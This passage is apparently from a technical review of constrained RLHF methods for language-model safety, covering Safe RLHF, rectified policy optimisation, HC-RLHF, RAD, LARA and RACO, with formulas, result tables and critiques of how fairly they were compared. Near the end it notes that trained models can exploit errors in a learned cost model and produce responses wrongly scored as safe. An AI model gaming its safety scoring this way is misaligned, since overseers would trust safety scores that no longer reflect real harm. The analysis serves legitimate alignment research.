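$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le 0$$

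The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.

The cost model learns both from comparisons and from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. The labels are needed to give a cost of zero a meaning, because adding 5 to every cost leaves every comparison unchanged. The model estimates the probability that a response with cost $C$ is unsafe as $e^C/(1+e^C)$, so a cost of 0 means a 50% chance, 5 means over 99% and $-5$ means under 1%.

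Dai, Pan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF in three rounds. The share of harmful responses to their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. They also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The smallest weight and the three largest improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 were more balanced but did worse than Safe RLHF.

This search was more thorough than those in most later papers, but it can't show whether the multiplier helped by finding a better weight or by changing the weight during training. Training another model with the weight fixed at the multiplier's final value would separate the two explanations.

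Safe RLHF has also done badly in tests by other researchers. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied it to Llama3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to be safe. Harmful prompts then succeeded more often on all seven safety benchmarks. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 14.4% on AdvBench and from 7.5% to 41.3% on HarmBench.

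Niu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have found the best settings for Safe RLHF. Still, one would expect this result from a limit that is too loose. If the starting model's average cost is far below zero, the multiplier falls to zero, and training makes the model more helpful but less safe until the average cost reaches the limit. A designer who starts from a safe model should therefore set the limit near that model's average cost.

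*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, and reports gains of about 34% in both safety and helpfulness.

### Very safe answers can offset unsafe ones

Safe RLHF limits the average cost over all prompts, so a low-cost response to one prompt can offset an unsafe response to another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They give an example of two prompts whose responses have costs of $-10$ and 5. The average of $-2.5$ meets the limit, although the second response is almost certainly unsafe.

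The scale of the cost makes the problem worse. Lowering a cost from $-5$ to $-10$ reduces the estimated chance of harm by less than one percentage point, yet it offsets 5 units of cost elsewhere. The two responses have an average estimated probability of harm of about 50%, so limiting that average to 5% instead would rule them out. Limiting the average of a better cost would therefore remove much of the problem, but a few prompts could still get unsafe answers every time.

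Peng and colleagues want every response to be safe. Their method, rectified policy optimisation, replaces each cost with $\max(0, C)$, so safe responses count as zero and can't offset unsafe ones. In the example, the average cost becomes 2.5. In each batch, safe responses train the model only to be helpful, while unsafe ones train it to be both helpful and safe.

They tested the idea on a model whose average cost was already below zero but whose responses were unsafe nearly half of the time. Training under the average limit made it no safer, whereas their method reduced the number of unsafe responses. They then compared full training runs on two models:

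| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Rectified | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
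| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Rectified | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

SACPO trains a model for safety and helpfulness one after the other, with the balance between them set by hand. It did not meet the limit on Llama3.2-3B, so it is a weak baseline for that model.

The results for Alpaca-7B are the best evidence that averaging matters. Safe RLHF and the rectified method reached similar average costs, but the rectified method more than halved the share of unsafe responses. On Llama3.2-3B, the rectified method also had a much lower average cost, so a stricter average limit might have closed some of the gap in unsafe responses.

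Peng and colleagues used the same cost model for training and for their first measure of safety. GPT-4's safety estimates were about 23 to 39 percentage points lower than the cost model's for the Safe RLHF and rectified models. The two measures used partly different prompts, so the cost model's errors may not explain the whole gap. The rectified method still ranked first on both models by GPT-4's estimates.

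The rectified method is also close to a weighted sum. Its penalty weight can only rise, up to a cap. A language model gives almost every possible response some probability, so the average of $\max(0, C)$ never reaches zero. With enough training, the weight therefore reaches its cap and stays there. The experiment mainly shows that $\max(0, C)$ is a better cost than $C$, whether the designer sets a limit or a weight.

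### A guarantee for the average

A model may meet its limit on the prompts that the developers happened to sample but exceed it on average over all prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this with a method called HC-RLHF:

1. Set some prompts aside for a final test.
2. Train on the rest under a stricter constraint, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average.
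3. Generate responses to the reserved prompts. From their $m$ costs, with average $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, calculate the upper confidence bound

$$\bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

4. Release the model if this bound is within the limit. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

Here $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of Student's $t$-distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. The chance of releasing a model whose true average exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$, as long as the sample average is close to normally distributed and users send the same mix of prompts as the sample.

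With 4,000 reserved prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin is only $1.28 \times 10/\sqrt{4000} \approx 0.2$. A sample that large estimates the average accurately, so the guarantee removes only a small source of error. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the cost model, and the test still allows very safe responses to offset unsafe ones.

The stricter constraint in step 2 discourages this kind of offsetting. With batches of 64 responses, the recommended settings would add about 0.7 standard deviations to the mean cost. The costs $-10$ and 5 have a mean of $-2.5$ and a standard deviation of 7.5, so the adjusted cost would be about 2.7, which exceeds a limit of zero.

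Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues ran 30 trials on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with $\delta = 0.1$. No trial produced an unsafe model, which is just enough to support a failure rate below 10%. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials did not show that the test can catch an unsafe model. On a 3-billion-parameter model, they tried five limits from 0 down to $-12$, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the limits of $-9$ and $-12$. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts and judged HC-RLHF less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29.

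The cost model was trained on comparisons alone, without the terms that Safe RLHF uses to give harmful responses positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. Zero therefore has no fixed meaning, and an average cost below zero doesn't indicate how many responses are harmful. This undermines a main argument for limits, that people can interpret them.

Other recent work deals with the training process. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two new methods converge and describes earlier ones as validated only empirically. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy that runs during training to meet the harmlessness constraints.

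### Limiting the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) drops the limit on the average. Its method, RAD, compares the trained policy's costs with those of a reference policy and requires, for every cost level $c$,

$$P_\pi(C > c) \le P_{\text{ref}}(C > c)$$

This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance. Suppose the reference policy's responses to two prompts have costs of $-3$ and $-2$. A trained policy with costs of $-10$ and $5$ has the same average cost but violates the condition, because half of its costs are above zero and none of the reference policy's are.

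For any one cost level, this is a chance constraint, which can be written as a bound on an average. RAD therefore amounts to a separate bound of this kind for every cost level, so an improvement at one level can't offset a violation at another. The designer can also give more weight to parts of the distribution, such as the worst tenth of responses. This controls a broad class of risk measures, including the conditional value at risk described earlier.

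The designer now has to choose a reference policy instead of a number. If the reference were the original Alpaca-7B, which gave unsafe responses more than half the time in Peng and colleagues' tests, an equally harmful policy would satisfy the constraint.

RAD produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF and remained competitive on helpfulness. Its advantage in harmlessness also held on tests unlike the training data. These results are encouraging for limits on the whole distribution, but the experiments compared RAD only with Safe RLHF and the starting model, so they don't show whether a tuned penalty on severe harm would do as well.

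### Calibrating a weight at inference time

A developer can also adjust the trade-off without further training by changing the score that best-of-$n$ sampling uses to pick a response. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, which scores each response by $r - \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is chosen to meet a limit on average cost and then used as an ordinary fixed weight.

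A fixed weight was not enough for the delivery robot, because many policies tied at the matching weight. The KL penalty removes such ties. For a given $\lambda$, there is only one best policy, and its probability for each response is the starting model's probability times $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. As $\lambda$ rises, this policy's average cost falls at a rate equal to the average variance of the cost within each prompt, divided by $\beta$. The average cost therefore changes smoothly and never rises, so a binary search can find the right weight.

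If the delivery robot has the same kind of penalty, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that takes each route a third of the time, its average damage falls gradually, from 0.70 at a weight of 5 to 0.50 at 6 and 0.30 at 7. Without the penalty, the best policy jumped from always taking the fast route to always taking the slow one. The penalty only helps if it is strong enough. With $\beta = 0.1$, almost the same fall happens between weights of 5.9 and 6.1.

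For an average bound with this penalty, a fixed weight can in principle give the same optimal policy as the limit, as long as some policy does strictly better than the limit. If a constrained language model outperforms one trained with a fixed weight, the reason must therefore be a poorly chosen weight or a difference in how training went.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues calibrated the weight on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. They used two models with 3 billion parameters, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen. To be cautious, they resampled the prompts 10,000 times and used a weight near the top of the resulting range, which took about two minutes. They got these results with Llama, choosing the best of 20 responses:

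| Limit on average cost | Calibrated weight | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None exists | – |

Tightening the limit from $-4.25$ to $-4.50$ multiplied the weight by about ten, because the search had few safer responses left to choose from. Such a sharp increase is a useful warning that the limit is nearly impossible to meet. But the limits are hard to interpret. The main experiments used $-4$ for Llama and $0.8$ for Qwen, because the two starting models had different average costs.

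On 1,024 test prompts, Safe RLHF had the best trade-off overall, and best-of-20 with the calibrated weight had the best among the methods that leave the Llama model unchanged. Best-of-20 scored as more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless on a separate pair of reward and cost models. SafeDPO (Kim and colleagues, 2025) solves a version of the Safe RLHF problem by supervised learning on preference data, without reinforcement learning. Its code was not public, so Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues wrote their own version.

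GPT-4o-mini, the other judge, gave nearly the same ratings whether the weight was zero, calibrated or larger. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini confuses helpfulness with harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. That is plausible, but the weight may also have changed the separate models' scores more than it changed the responses. Human ratings would help to settle the question.

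### Improving training with fixed weights

Some researchers keep the weights and change how training uses them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with a separate loss for each objective. A step that reduces the weighted sum of the losses can still make one objective worse. Their method, RACO, tries to avoid this:

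1. Calculate the gradient of each loss and add them up with the user's weights.
2. Search near the resulting direction for a correction that improves the worst-off objective.
3. Cap each objective's share of the correction at the user's weight for it.
4. Add the correction to the original direction and take a step.

Suppose the user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and safety a weight of 0.2, and the correction would weigh them equally. The cap reduces safety's share from 0.5 to 0.2, so the correction can't override the user's priorities.

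Chen and colleagues prove that if RACO training converges with a suitable step size, it converges to a point where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Training on an ordinary weighted sum aims for the same kind of solution. A neural network has many such solutions, so RACO may still reach a better one by taking a different path during training.

RACO consistently reached better trade-offs than other multi-objective methods in tests on summarisation and safety with models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Some of the poor results for fixed weights may therefore be due to the training algorithm rather than to the weights. But a user still can't tell from a weight of 0.2 on a safety loss how often the model will respond harmfully.

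### How fair the comparisons are

| Method | Parameters | Fixed weights in the comparison | Judges of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 7 billion | Seven | People and GPT-4 |
| Rectified policy optimisation | 3 and 7 billion | None, but SACPO has a hand-set balance | The training cost model and GPT-4 |
| HC-RLHF | 1.5 and 3 billion | None | The training cost model and GPT-4 |
| LARA | 3 billion | Zero, the calibrated weight and a larger one | A separate cost model and GPT-4o-mini |

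Only the first of these papers searched for a good fixed weight to compare with a constrained method. Constrained GRPO, described earlier, was compared with only two sets of weights in its driving experiment. Moskovitz and colleagues made the fairest comparison, but they used GPT-2 and were trying to prevent overoptimisation rather than harm.

Using the training cost model as a judge favours any method that exploits its errors. Strict limits make those errors more important. In the score $r - \lambda c$, an error of 0.1 in the cost has the same effect as an error of $0.1\lambda$ in the reward, which is more than 1.7 at the weight of 17.37 in the LARA experiment. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss from optimising an inaccurate reward grows exponentially with the size of the error, and also as the KL penalty weakens.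 A very strict limit on a learned cost could therefore make a model less safe in practice.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also calculated the highest reward any method could achieve for a given amount of drift. On safety and summarisation tasks, best-of-$n$ sampling came close to this maximum, while PPO, GRPO and DPO (which trains directly on preference pairs) fell well short. Two trained models may differ simply because one had a better training run. Repeated runs would help rule this out, but the comparison of HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF at different limits used only one run for each.

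The models trained with the methods in the table are also small by the standards of 2026, with at most 7 billion parameters, although Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues repeated their calibration on one with 8 billion. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, used a model with only 70 million parameters to check that their constrained algorithm converges. Larger models may recognise harmful requests more reliably and need to refuse less often, which would ease the conflict between the two objectives. They may also be better at finding responses that a cost model wrongly scores as safe.
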